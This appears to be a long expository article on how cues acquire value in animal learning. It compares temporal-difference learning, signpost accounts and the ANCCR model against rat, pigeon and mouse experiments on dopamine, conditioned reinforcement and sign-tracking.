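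TD learning predicts the response to the tone, whose value came from the light and doesn't depend on any memory of food, but it doesn't predict the loss of the response to the light. A caching learner that had never experienced the light followed by bad food would respond to the light as before, so the animals must have remembered what it led to. This is surprising given Parkinson's result, in which the same kind of cue still reinforced pressing after the food was spoiled. Rigoli proposes that the first cue is partly a means to food and partly an incentive in its own right, while the second cue is only an incentive.

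That may be right, but an animal can salivate at a tone or become restless when it sounds without wanting to hear it. The tone may just trigger the reaction that the light used to trigger. Working for the tone would be better evidence, but Rigoli points out that nobody has yet spoiled the food and then run the new-response test with a second-order cue.

Fear passes along a chain of cues in a similar way. In other experiments, rats learned that one cue came before a shock, and then that a second cue came before the first. The experimenters then presented the first cue without shock until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still reacted to the second. The TD rule predicts this too, because it changes a cue's value only when the animal meets that cue.

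### Are the cues only signposts?

In *Conditioned Reinforcement* (1994), Williams described two decades of challenges to the idea that cues acquire value of their own, and thought the idea had survived them. Shahan (2010), in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, was less sure. He explored the possibility that cues are signposts, which an animal seeks out because they help it find food rather than because they have value of their own.

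Some of the evidence for the signpost account comes from *observing responses*. A pigeon has a key that delivers food from time to time during some periods and never during others, and nothing shows which kind of period it is in. Pecking a second key turns on a colour, say green if food is available and red if it is not. Pigeons keep pecking this second key even though doing so has no effect on the food. Dinsmoor (1983), in *Observing and conditioned reinforcement*, describes the controversy over why.

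One explanation is that green has become a conditioned reinforcer because it is on when food arrives. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* objects that, by the same reasoning, red should put the bird off. Suppose the periods that green and red signal are equally common and worth 1 and 0, so that the bird's estimate before the peck is 0.5. Leaving discounting aside, green gives a TD error of +0.5 and red an error of −0.5. These errors average zero, so training an actor on them would not sustain pecking. To explain observing, a TD account needs a further assumption, such as that the bird learns more from good news than from bad.

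Alternatively, information may be rewarding in itself, or it may be useful. For example, a pigeon that sees red can stop wasting pecks on the food key. The second explanation fits the signpost account well and has some support in people. Case, Fantino and Wixted reported in 1985 that people kept producing bad-news signals only if the signals helped them respond more efficiently.

Shahan's main evidence is that the persistence of pigeons' pecking depended on food and not on the value of the cue they pecked for. Researchers in his tradition measure the strength of an action by how well it survives disruption, such as feeding the animal beforehand or stopping the food. Actions survive better in situations where food is frequent. In a 2005 experiment that Thrailkill describes, Shahan and Podlesnik let pigeons produce informative colours about every 15 seconds in one condition and about every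 60 seconds in another, with the same amount of food in both. The birds pecked faster for the more frequent colours, but their pecking survived disruption no better in that condition. In a later experiment, free food made the colours poorer predictors. The birds pecked for them less, but the pecking was harder to disrupt.

How much this counts against conditioned value depends on whether persistence is the right measure. The birds did peck faster for more frequent cues, which would satisfy a TD theorist. In *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006) themselves found that how often a food cue appeared affected behaviour, and they judged this consistent with cues and food reinforcing behaviour in similar ways. When Thrailkill tried the persistence test with tokens, he got nearly the reverse of the 2005 result. Earning tokens at a higher rate had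 no consistent effect on how fast his pigeons pecked, but it made their pecking slightly harder to disrupt. He counts this as weak support for the view that tokens strengthen behaviour.

Shahan also suggests that food itself may work as a signpost. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* cites an experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which, once a pigeon had got food in one place, it had to go to another place to get more. The birds learned to switch, so the food had not simply strengthened whatever they had just done. Children behaved similarly in a later study. The experiment shows that food can carry information about where to go next, but an animal must still value something for that information to be useful, and these pigeons moved because they wanted more food.

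A more direct test is whether animals will work for a cue that predicts reward well but has no cached value. Sharpe and colleagues ran this test by varying the order of training. Two groups of rats heard a noise followed by a tone twelve times, and both learned that the tone came before two sugar pellets. One group heard the noise-tone sequence before the tone ever came with sugar, and the other group heard it afterwards.

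| Order of training | Did the noise send rats to the food cup? | Did rats press a lever for the noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and tone first, then tone and sugar (22 rats) | Yes | No |
| Tone and sugar first, then noise and tone (15 rats) | Yes | Yes |

Both groups pressed for the tone. The rats in the first group had clearly learned that the noise was connected with sugar, because they went to the food cup when they heard it, but they pressed no more for it than for a control sound. TD learning predicts this result. When the first group heard the noise followed by the tone, the tone had no value, so the error was 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the noise gained no value. For the second group, the tone already had a value of up to 1, so the error was as much as 0.9.

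The signpost account can't easily explain the difference. The experimenters had removed the food cup during the lever tests, so none of the sounds could direct the rats to food, yet the rats still worked for some of them. The result fits poorly with Burke's finding that expecting a particular food can be enough to make a cue reinforcing. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that a cue may need to be paired with something valuable during training before a rat will work for it, but they call the idea speculative.

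Neither account explains all the results. Cached value explains why rats will learn a new action to produce the cue for a food that now disgusts them. If the cue were only a signpost to that food, they should not learn the action. The signpost account better explains the results with Bula's yellow chip, and with people who seek out bad news only when it helps them respond more efficiently. Since the same rats can use a sound as a guide to the food cup and also refuse to work to hear it, guidance and value are probably separate properties that a cue can acquire, often at the same time.

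### Money and other generalized reinforcers

Most conditioned reinforcers in the laboratory are paired with one reward, but money is linked to thousands. Skinner called a reinforcer linked to two or more primary rewards *generalized*. He assumed that such reinforcers are more effective than others, and later writers have generally assumed the same. They reason that food tokens appeal only to the hungry, while someone with money nearly always lacks something it can buy. Skinner also counted other people's attention and approval as generalized reinforcers.

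Skinner's proposal about generalized conditioned reinforcers is plausible but has very little evidence behind it. In *Pigeons' demand and preference for specific and generalized conditioned reinforcers*, Tan and Hackenberg (2015) remark that the experimental work had scarcely begun more than sixty years after he proposed it. They trained six pigeons to earn green tokens exchangeable for food, red tokens for water and white tokens for either. They then raised the number of pecks required for each token and measured how many tokens the birds still earned.

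The white tokens ranked below food tokens and above water tokens, both in how many pecks per token the birds would keep making and in which tokens they preferred when they could choose between two kinds. White tokens did best only when tokens took the fewest pecks to earn and the birds could earn just one kind at a time, and even then the difference from food tokens was not statistically clear. The comparison put white tokens at a slight disadvantage, because a bird had to make one more peck to choose between food and water. An earlier study by DeFulio and colleagues gave Skinner more support. As the number of pecks required per token rose, pigeons cut back somewhat less on generalized tokens than on specific ones, especially when they were hungry.

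How the birds used their white tokens may be more informative than how hard they worked for them. They exchanged most of the white tokens for water when the alternative was a food token, and for food when the alternative was a water token. They used the white token to get whichever reward the other token couldn't provide, as expected if the token was a means to a reward. Their choices gave no sign that pairing a token with two rewards had made it worth more than the better of the two.

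The nearest thing to a controlled test of money in people is an addiction treatment that gives patients vouchers when their urine shows no trace of the drug. Thrailkill cites a trial with people dependent on cocaine in which 58.6% of those offered vouchers were abstinent after a twelve-month programme, against 25.7% of those who had standard counselling. The gains from such programmes commonly shrink once the vouchers stop. People will change their behaviour for a piece of paper, but these patients knew what the vouchers would buy, and the vouchers kept their value. As with Wolfe's chimpanzees, nobody tested whether they would still work for the token after the goods it bought had been made less desirable.

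## Whether dopamine carries the transferred value

The lever experiments show that cues can acquire value, but not how the brain assigns it. If brains work as TD learning describes, something in them should behave like the TD error. The usual candidate is dopamine, a chemical that some midbrain neurons release in other parts of the brain. Much of it goes to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex. Most of the experiments have measured it in its lower part, the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens.

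### The prediction-error hypothesis

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys with the errors of a TD learner. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* summarises the classic recordings, in which the neurons fire four or five times a second at rest and faster when an unexpected reward arrives. Once a cue regularly precedes the reward, they fire faster at the cue and no longer react to the reward. If the reward then fails to arrive, their firing drops below the resting rate.

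The TD errors in the light-tone-food chain followed the same pattern, moving from the food to the light and turning negative when the food was omitted.

The hypothesis identifies dopamine with the error, δ, not the reward signal, r, which is the same whether or not the animal expected the food. People often call dopamine the brain's reward signal, which confuses δ with r.

Later recordings fitted the theory more closely. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps and more than one reward. The total reward still to come was highest in the middle of the sequence, and dopamine responses tracked the difference between this total and what the monkeys had expected. The responses also seem to reflect how much the monkey values a reward, not just its size. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, reports that in one case monkeys chose a safe reward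 and a gamble equally often, even though the gamble gave less on average, and that their dopamine neurons responded about equally to both.

### Whether the signal moves back gradually

A simple TD learner passes its error back one step per trial. If dopamine carries this error, then partway through training a burst of dopamine should appear somewhere between the cue and the reward, but for years nobody found one.

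In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) trained mice for three weeks with an odour that began two seconds before water. In the ventral striatum, the dopamine response to the expected water shrank within the first week, but a response to the odour appeared only after two weeks. This order fits TD learning, because the moment just before the water should gain value first. But the prediction error should then have appeared somewhere in the two seconds between odour and water.

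Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, found a gradual shift in both dopamine cell activity and dopamine release in the ventral striatum of mice. Schultz describes these shifting signals as small and present only in some tasks, so earlier experiments could easily have missed them. A sudden jump from reward to cue wouldn't have refuted TD learning, since a learner with long eligibility traces corrects the cue's value directly from the final outcome. The gradual shift is good evidence specifically for TD learning with short traces.

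Two other findings by Menegas and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Mice that had already learned many odours began licking more for a new rewarded odour within ten trials, but even after fifteen, dopamine in the ventral striatum responded no differently to it than to an unrewarded one. If the odour's value was driving the licking, dopamine should have reflected that value by then. At the back of the striatum, dopamine rose in response to new odours, air puffs and quiet tones, and stayed above its resting level when expected water did not come. The hypothesis can therefore be true of only some dopamine neurons.

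Dopamine reflects more than cached value. In *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023), rats looked for rewards in a changing maze. Their dopamine rose as they ran towards a reward, in proportion to the value of each place. Some of these values changed step by step along the path the rat had taken, as in TD learning. Others changed throughout the maze, as if the rat had worked them out from a map.

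*Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* reports that animals' dopamine response to a food cue fell at once after they had eaten freely for half an hour. A cached value would not have changed so soon, unless the animals had already learned a separate value for being full.

### Stimulating dopamine neurons between neutral cues

Because recordings can't show that dopamine causes a cue to gain value, experimenters use optogenetics. They give dopamine neurons a light-sensitive protein, then activate them with light from an optical fibre. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) found in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* that stimulating the neurons as a reward arrived made rats respond more to the reward's cue afterwards. But a rat might go to the food cup because the cue has value or because it expects food there, and most studies of this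 kind did not separate the two.

The noise-and-tone experiment offered a way to do so, because the noise gained no value when the tone after it had none. If dopamine is the error, stimulating dopamine neurons as the tone begins should supply the missing error. The noise should then gain value, and the rats should press for it. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues tested this prediction in three experiments, reported in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020).

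In the first, eight rats had the light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons, and eight control rats received the laser light without it. All the rats learned that a lamp came on before a sound, X. The experimenters then played a second sound, C, together with the lamp, and X followed as before. Because the lamp already predicted X, the rats should have learned nothing about C. On eight of these trials, the experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons for one second as X began. They then paired X with sugar pellets for four days.

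The stimulation did affect learning. When the stimulated rats heard C, they spent more time at the food cup than when they heard a control sound, while the other rats did not. The stimulated rats had apparently learned that C led to X, and later combined this with learning that X led to sugar. But when the experimenters gave them levers that produced the sounds, they pressed no more for C than for the control sound. They did press for X, which had come directly before sugar.

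The second experiment used 14 rats in each group and a simpler sequence. One sound came before another twelve times, with stimulation at the start of the second sound. Later, sugar followed the second sound. Once again, the rats would not work for the first sound. They also lost their usual tendency to go to the food cup when they heard it, whereas added value should have strengthened that tendency.

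Sharpe and colleagues had seen the same loss in unstimulated rats that heard the pair 48 times, so stimulation need not have damaged learning. After that much repetition, a rat seems to treat the second sound following the first as a different event from the second sound alone, so what it later learns about the sound alone doesn't carry over. On this interpretation, dopamine had sped up learning of the sequence.

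The third experiment used food from the start. One sound led to sugar only if a lamp had come on first, and another led to sugar only if the lamp had not. Six rats received dopamine stimulation after the lamp 280 times in all. They learned the rule faster than six control rats, but they pressed no more than the controls to turn on the lamp.

These results count against the idea that a burst of dopamine simply adds value to whatever came before it. But the lever test was not very sensitive. In the first experiment, X had come before sugar 96 times, yet chance alone would produce a preference for X over the control sound as large as the rats' about one time in 27. Eight stimulations might have given C some value that the test couldn't detect. The third experiment used many more stimulations but few rats, and both groups already pressed more for the lamp than for the sounds, perhaps because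 it was mounted above the levers.

### Stimulation that makes a cue valuable

Defenders of the TD account point to many experiments where dopamine stimulation works much like reward. Schultz cites studies in which monkeys and rodents repeat actions that excite their dopamine neurons, and mice avoid a chamber where experimenters inhibit those neurons. The rats in Sharpe's first experiment also pressed a lever to stimulate their dopamine neurons, so the stimulation was strong enough to affect behavior. An actor-critic learner would do the same. But these results show only that dopamine can reinforce an action, not that it can give value to a cue.

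Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, tested dopamine's effect on cues more directly. They repeatedly presented rats with a seven-second light and sound while stimulating dopamine neurons, without ever giving food. The cue came to excite dopamine neurons by itself and to change the rats' behaviour. Stimulating some of these neurons gave the cue an incentive value of its own, while stimulating others made it trigger vigorous movement. Sharpe and colleagues accept that many direct pairings of this kind can produce a cue that rats will work for.

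Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the circuit that computes the error. They gave mice an odour and, on three-quarters of trials, followed it by stimulating dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens at a strength matched to a drop of water. Dopamine gradually began to rise at the odour and to dip when the stimulation was omitted. D1 neurons, a group of neurons in the striatum, also came to respond more strongly to the odour, and their response persisted as if it represented the odour's value.

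The experimenters then stimulated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began, stayed slightly below its resting level while the stimulation continued, and fell when it stopped. The TD formula gives this pattern if the activity of D1 neurons stands for V and there is no reward. With γ at 0.9, a value that jumps from 0 to 1 gives an error of +0.9. A value that stays at 1 gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and a value that drops back to 0 gives −1. At least one circuit in the brain can therefore do the subtraction that TD learning needs.

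The dopamine responses that Campbell's mice learned were only about 5% as large as their response to unexpected water. This may be partly because only one side of the brain was stimulated. Campbell and colleagues also suggest that the stimulation may have lacked something that normally accompanies a natural reward.

Sharpe and colleagues consider their results consistent with the experiments in which stimulation gave a cue value. They propose that a brief burst tied to an outside event teaches an animal what leads to what, while longer or less closely tied bursts can add value. The cue in Saunders's experiment had no second event to become linked to, unlike the cues in theirs. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the findings, but it is awkward for the TD hypothesis, because ordinary conditioning, which the hypothesis was meant to explain, also has a second event, the food that follows the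 cue.

### Learning backwards from reward

Some researchers now reject the TD account of dopamine altogether. Their main alternative is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In this model, when a reward arrives, an animal learns by looking back at which cues came before it. Dopamine controls whether and how much the animal learns from the event.

What the animal stores is P(cue | reward), the proportion of rewards that the cue preceded. To decide how to behave, it needs the opposite quantity, P(reward | cue), the chance that reward will follow the cue. It gets this from Bayes' rule:

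P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a tone sounds ten times an hour and sugar comes once an hour, always after a tone. P(cue | reward) is then 1. Rewards are a tenth as common as tones, so the chance that sugar will follow any given tone is 1 × 1/10, or 10%.

The two parts of the calculation should cover the same stretch of past experience. If an animal's memory covers about an hour and six rewards arrive in that time, each supplies a sixth of the evidence about what comes before reward, whereas if fifty arrive, each supplies a fiftieth. This leads to the unusual prediction that an animal should learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the time between them.

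Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this with thirsty mice that heard a brief tone before a drop of sugar water. Mice with trials a minute apart began licking in anticipation after about 94 trials. Those with trials ten minutes apart needed about 9, so both groups learned in roughly the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after roughly 36 trials in the first group and 4 in the second. In both groups this response came before the licking, whereas Menegas and colleagues had found the reverse order in their experienced mice.

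| Arrangement | Pairings with sugar before anticipatory licking |
|---|---|
| Half a minute between trials | 176 |
| One minute between trials | 94 |
| Five minutes between trials | 17 |
| Ten minutes between trials | 9 |
| One hour between trials | 3.6 (1.3 if the rule held exactly) |
| One minute between trials, sugar on half of them | 45 |

The last arrangement is the most informative because it changed the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. Leaving out half the rewards doubled the time between rewards, and the mice needed about half as many rewards to learn. The spacing of rewards therefore mattered, rather than the spacing of cues. Keeping mice in the apparatus longer after their trials did not speed up learning, and playing an unrelated tone during the long waits did not slow it.

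TD learning doesn't predict this rule, because the modeller chooses the learning rate, α. Burke and colleagues found that a standard TD model fitted their data far worse than ANCCR did, but the gap was much smaller when they made its learning rate proportional to the time between rewards. They call this change ad hoc because nothing in TD learning justifies it. That is fair, but a rule about how fast values change doesn't show whether a cue gets its value from the state that follows.

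Their findings on missing rewards challenge TD learning more directly. In mice that got sugar on half the trials, a dopamine response to the tone emerged after about 25 trials without sugar, but a dip at the missing sugar emerged only after about 107. In TD learning, the dip should emerge no later than the response to the tone. In the light-tone-food chain, the tone was worth 0.5 after one trial while the light was still worth 0. Leaving out the food on the second trial would have produced an error of −0.5 before the light had any value.

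A neuron that fires only four or five times a second can't slow down much, so dips are harder to detect than bursts. But this probably doesn't fully explain why the dip developed later than the response to the tone, because that response had reached 95% of its final size before the dip reached half of its own. A TD model might account for the delay if the animal learns when to expect the reward only after learning that the cue predicts it. ANCCR predicts the delay because it counts a missing reward as an event only once the link between cue and reward is strong enough.

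ANCCR also correctly predicted when dopamine would climb steadily towards a reward. Such climbs are hard to explain with TD learning, because an animal that can foresee the increase should show no error. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, played mice an eight-second tone before giving them sugar. Dopamine climbed during the tone only when the tone's pitch changed steadily and trials were about 8 seconds apart on average, rather than 55. TD theorists have proposed explanations for such climbs, for instance that the animal is unsure how near the reward is and keeps correcting its estimate, but they would still need to explain why the wait before the trial matters.

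### Extra rewards with and without a warning

An animal can respond less to a cue even though reward follows it as often as before. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained 30 mice with an odour, A, that was followed by water on 75% of trials. They then gave some of the mice extra water with no cue before it. These mice licked less in response to A, and their dopamine response to A fell. Other mice received the same extra water after a new odour, C. They licked as much as before in response to A, and their dopamine response to A fell only slightly.

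Under the simplest version of ANCCR, the two groups should have behaved alike. In each group, A came before only half of the rewards, so looking back from reward to cue would weaken A equally in both.

TD learning can explain the difference through the value of waiting. The error when A appears is γV(A) minus the value of the wait before it. For the light in the earlier chain, this was 0.81 − 0.07 = 0.74. If unannounced rewards raised the value of the wait to 0.3, the error would fall to 0.51, even though A would still predict reward just as well. When C announces the extra water, the wait ends at C, some seconds before the water arrives. Discounting over those seconds means the water raises the value of the wait less.

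The explanation works only if the model describes the wait in the right way. Qian and colleagues tried four descriptions.

- With no states for the wait at all, TD learning predicted no difference between the groups.
- With a separate state for every moment of the wait, it predicted that A would weaken in both groups.
- With one state for the whole wait, it gave the right pattern, but only with a steeper discount than other experiments suggest.
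- With an early and a late state, and a mouse that becomes steadily more confident of being in the late one, it fitted well with a realistic discount.

A theory has a good deal of freedom when researchers can choose the description that fits best. Qian and colleagues answered this concern by training small neural networks on the same sequence of odours and rewards, using only the TD error. The networks reproduced the results and developed internal states similar to the early and late ones. The mice's licking also gave some independent support. After an odour that meant no water for at least ten seconds, mice in the group with unannounced rewards stopped licking and then slowly resumed, as if they were becoming more confident that the next trial was near.

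In a reply defending ANCCR, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue that the mice treated A and C as partly the same because both led to water. If so, every reward in the group with C still followed a familiar kind of cue, which would have protected A. As evidence, they point out that Qian's mice learned about C unusually fast. They concede that neither ANCCR nor TD models naturally include this generalization, so they have to add it, much as Qian and colleagues had to find a suitable description of the wait.

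Qian's model also predicts that A should weaken more if the extra water comes sooner after C, because discounting would reduce the value of the wait by less. Generalization between the odours gives no obvious reason to expect this, so testing the prediction might help to decide between these explanations.

Jeong and colleagues also report an experiment that is difficult for simple TD learning to explain. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar half the time. The experimenters then played A without sugar for five days, and the mice stopped responding to it. Next they played only B for several days, still with sugar on half the trials. After a period without sugar for either tone, both were rewarded again. The mice quickly recovered their response to B but were slow to relearn A. Other mice, which had heard A without sugar but had not had the B-only days, relearned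 A quickly.

In a simple TD learner, the value of A should not change on days when the animal never hears it. In ANCCR, each reward that arrives without A weakens the memory that A comes before reward. In a related experiment that mixed the two kinds of trial, suppressing dopamine neurons when sugar followed B prevented this weakening. Jeong and colleagues tested the kind of neural network that Qian had used, but it did not reproduce the slow relearning they found when the trials were mixed.

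### Expecting sugar and valuing the tone

Most of the evidence in the dispute over ANCCR comes from dopamine recordings and from mice licking at a spout. Licking is a good measure of whether a mouse expects sugar, but it doesn't show whether the mouse would work to hear the tone that predicts it. In Sharpe's experiment, a sound made rats expect sugar, but they didn't value the sound itself. A theory could therefore correctly describe how animals learn which cues come before reward without explaining what makes them work for a cue.

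ANCCR needs some further step to explain why rats press for a tone after the food cup has been removed, or for the cue to a food that now disgusts them. TD learning explains both through the cue's stored value. But if dopamine is the error that stores this value, 280 dopamine bursts should have made rats work harder for the lamp in Sharpe's experiment, and they did not.

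## Sign-tracking and goal-tracking: approaching the cue or the food

An animal that values a cue may go to it even when the food arrives somewhere else. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described teaching a raccoon to put coins in a metal box to earn food. It was slow to let go of a single coin, and when it had two it kept rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, much as raccoons handle food. The Brelands also taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank". The pigs worked quickly and eagerly at first, but over the following weeks they started dropping the coins on the way, pushing them around with their snouts and tossing them in the air. This handling delayed the animals' food even though they were hungry.

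The coins had regularly come before food, so a TD learner would have given them value too. But that value is only a number and doesn't determine whether an animal carries a coin or roots at it. The raccoon and the pigs treated the coins as their species treat food, and the TD rule doesn't explain why.

Pigeons similarly start to peck a small disc, or key, that lights up just before grain arrives, even though the grain comes whether or not they peck. In *Auto-maintenance in the Pigeon* (1969), David and Harriet Williams changed this arrangement so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. A pigeon that left the key alone would have received all the grain, but the birds kept pecking and lost food.

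This is the strongest evidence that an animal can pursue a predictor at the expense of the reward, because the pigeons still wanted the grain and got less of it by pecking. A rat that works for the cue to a food it now dislikes gives up nothing it wants. A pigeon would have left the key alone if it had planned, or if its pecking had depended on an actor trained by the TD error. If the light has a value of 0.5, a peck that leads to darkness and no grain gives an error of 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which makes pecking less likely. Holding back brings grain and an error of +0.5. The pecking therefore seems to come from the value of the light itself, which attracts the bird whatever the approach leads to.

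TD learning can explain why the light keeps that value. If the bird pecks on 60% of trials, grain still follows the light on the other 40%, so the light is worth about 0.4. If the bird pecks less, grain follows the light more often, the light gains value and pecking increases again. Uncertainty may also make the cue more attractive. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reports that rats respond more to a cue that is sometimes followed by food than to one that always is. This is a problem for the idea that approach simply reflects cached value, because the less reliable cue should be worth less.

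In the 1970s Eliot Hearst and Herbert Jenkins put the key and the grain far apart in a long box. Pigeons ran to the lit key, pecked it and often got back too late to eat much. Hearst and Jenkins called this behaviour *sign-tracking*. The running may have been automatic, but it took the birds to the light and away from the food, which suggests that the light did more than trigger a pecking reflex in the way Pavlov's metronome triggered salivation.

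### The lever and the food tray

Most of the later work uses rats. A lever slides into the chamber, stays for about eight seconds and withdraws, and then food arrives in a nearby tray. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the food. Some rats go to the lever and sniff, press or gnaw it, which is sign-tracking. Others go to the tray as soon as the lever appears and wait, which is *goal-tracking*. Unlike the pigeons, the rats don't lose any food by going to the lever.

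Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, point out that Zener had seen the same difference in dogs in the 1930s. When a bell announced food, some dogs moved towards the bell and then backed up to eat, some glanced at it and then stared at the food pan, and others looked back and forth. Pavlov was unlikely to see this because he restrained his dogs.

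Meyer and colleagues score each rat by averaging three measures taken while the lever is out.

- **Response bias:** (lever presses − tray entries) / (lever presses + tray entries).
- **Probability difference:** the share of trials with a lever press minus the share with a tray entry.
- **Latency score:** (average delay before the first tray entry − average delay before the first lever press) / 8, with delays in seconds.

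Each measure runs from −1, for a rat that goes only to the tray, to +1, for one that goes only to the lever. Suppose a rat presses the lever 30 times and enters the tray 10 times, so its bias is 20/40, or 0.5. It presses on 90% of trials and enters the tray on 30%, a difference of 0.6. It reaches the lever after two seconds and the tray after six, which gives 4/8, or 0.5. Its score is the average of the three, about 0.53.

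In a sample of 1,878 rats, Meyer and colleagues classed 35% as sign-trackers, with scores of at least 0.5, and 30% as goal-trackers, with scores of −0.5 or below. The remaining 35% did some of each. The researchers acknowledge that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Other laboratories use different ones, so a rat classed as a sign-tracker in one experiment might not be in another.

Both kinds of rat learn that the lever predicts food. They learn their different responses at about the same rate, and rats that get the lever and the food at unrelated times learn neither response. But sign-trackers value the lever more than goal-trackers do. In one experiment that Meyer and colleagues reanalysed, a rat's score correlated at 0.62 with how hard it later worked to make the lever appear.

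Whether an animal sign-tracks or goal-tracks depends on the cue as well as the animal. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* notes that sign-tracking is more likely when the cue is a localized object that the animal can handle, and goal-tracking is more likely when the cue is diffuse or the food is especially palatable. Sounds produce only goal-tracking in rats. A rat may value a sound without approaching it, so failure to approach a cue is weak evidence that the cue has no value.

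### Dopamine in the two kinds of rat

In 2011 Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens while rats learned the lever task. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues, 2014) describes the results. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response moved from the food to the lever over training, as the prediction-error hypothesis predicts. In goal-trackers, it did not move. Dopamine rose modestly at both the lever and the food, and the response to the food persisted.

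Flagel and colleagues also gave rats flupentixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, before each of seven training sessions. Neither kind of rat showed its usual response while on the drug. In an eighth session without it, the would-be sign-trackers behaved like untrained rats. The goal-trackers went to the tray about as much as rats that had never received the drug, so they had learned during the drugged sessions.

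A single TD account does not easily explain either finding. It assigns one value to the lever being out, and that value depends on how well the lever predicts food. Since both kinds of rat had learned the prediction, both should have had a large prediction error when the lever appeared and almost none when the food arrived. Blocking the error should also have prevented both from learning.

Even sign-tracking is hard to explain with an ordinary TD learner that chooses actions by their results, because going straight to the tray is the shortest route to the food. When Lesaint and colleagues combined such a learner with a planner, the simulated rats all preferred the tray, however much weight each system had, because the two systems arrived at the same values.

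There are reasons for caution about the dopamine findings. Flagel's rats were selectively bred, and Duffer, Gillis and Morrison (2023) note in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens* that in ordinary sign-trackers the dopamine response to the lever changes only subtly, if at all, during training. The drug results also do not fully agree with experiments by Sharpe and colleagues, in which dopamine stimulation helped rats learn which events lead to which. Goal-trackers apparently learned that the lever leads to food even while their dopamine receptors were blocked. Dopamine might speed up this kind of learning without being necessary for it.

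Dopamine also affects behaviour that a rat has already learned. When Saunders and Robinson injected the dopamine blocker flupentixol into the nucleus accumbens of trained rats, sign-tracking fell from the first trial, before the rats could have learned anything new, while goal-tracking hardly changed. Supporters of the incentive salience theory, according to which dopamine makes a cue attractive, cite this result as evidence.

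### Models with two kinds of learning

Lesaint and colleagues explain the two kinds of rat by combining a planner with an unusual TD learner. The planner prefers the tray. The TD learner attaches values to separate features, such as the lever and the tray, where an ordinary one would value the whole situation. Its error is

δ = r + γV(next feature) − V(feature)

The feature is whatever the rat's action is directed at, and the next feature is the most valuable one the rat could turn to afterwards. A rat that goes to the lever therefore updates the lever's value but not the tray's.

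The model scores each action by

(1 − ω) × planner's score + ω × V(feature)

where ω (omega) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the feature values count. The planner gives its best action 0 and worse ones a negative score. Suppose it gives the tray 0 and the lever −0.2, while the feature values are 0.4 for the tray and 0.9 for the lever. With ω at 0.1, the tray scores 0.04 and the lever −0.09, so the rat probably goes to the tray. With ω at 0.8, the tray scores 0.32 and the lever 0.68, and the rat probably goes to the lever.

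The lever ends up with the higher feature value because it appears only when food is coming. The tray is there all the time, and its value falls when a rat checks it between trials and finds it empty. If we ignore discounting and assume that the tray's value moves halfway towards 1 whenever food arrives and drops by a tenth during each wait, it settles at about 0.82 at the start of each trial, and the food produces an error of about 0.18. If the value instead drops by half during each wait, it starts each trial at only 0.33, and the error is 0.67. This recurring error would explain why goal-trackers keep showing a dopamine response to food they fully expect.

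The model therefore predicts that longer waits between trials will produce more sign-tracking and a larger dopamine response to the food. Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) found both in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*. Because the prediction came before the experiment, these results are good evidence that rats value the lever and the tray separately. But Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019) point out in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* that the effect depends only on the feature learner, so it isn't evidence for a second system that plans. Burke, Taylor and colleagues also found that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, so longer waits might strengthen the lever's value for a different reason.

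When Cinotti and colleagues simulated Lee's experiment, they got the right dopamine response only after changing the model so that the rat focuses on the tray, not the food, while it eats. They also failed to reproduce one detail of the behaviour. After short waits, Lee's rats went to the tray during the first four seconds and to the lever during the last four. The simulated rats did more of their goal-tracking in the last four seconds, as a planner should, because the food is about to arrive.

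Kaveri and Nakahara (2014), in *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking*, keep a single prediction but divide it into two parts:

V = V(sign) + V(goal)

The sign component attaches to the cue itself, and the animal learns it mainly through the TD error. The goal component attaches to the memory of food that the cue brings to mind, and the animal can learn it from pairings of cue and food without a TD error. Sign-trackers learn the first component quickly and the second slowly, while goal-trackers do the reverse. When Kaveri and Nakahara switched off updating of the reward prediction for seven simulated sessions, the model still learned that the cue brings food to mind. Goal-tracking then appeared quickly once updating resumed, as it had in Flagel's rats.

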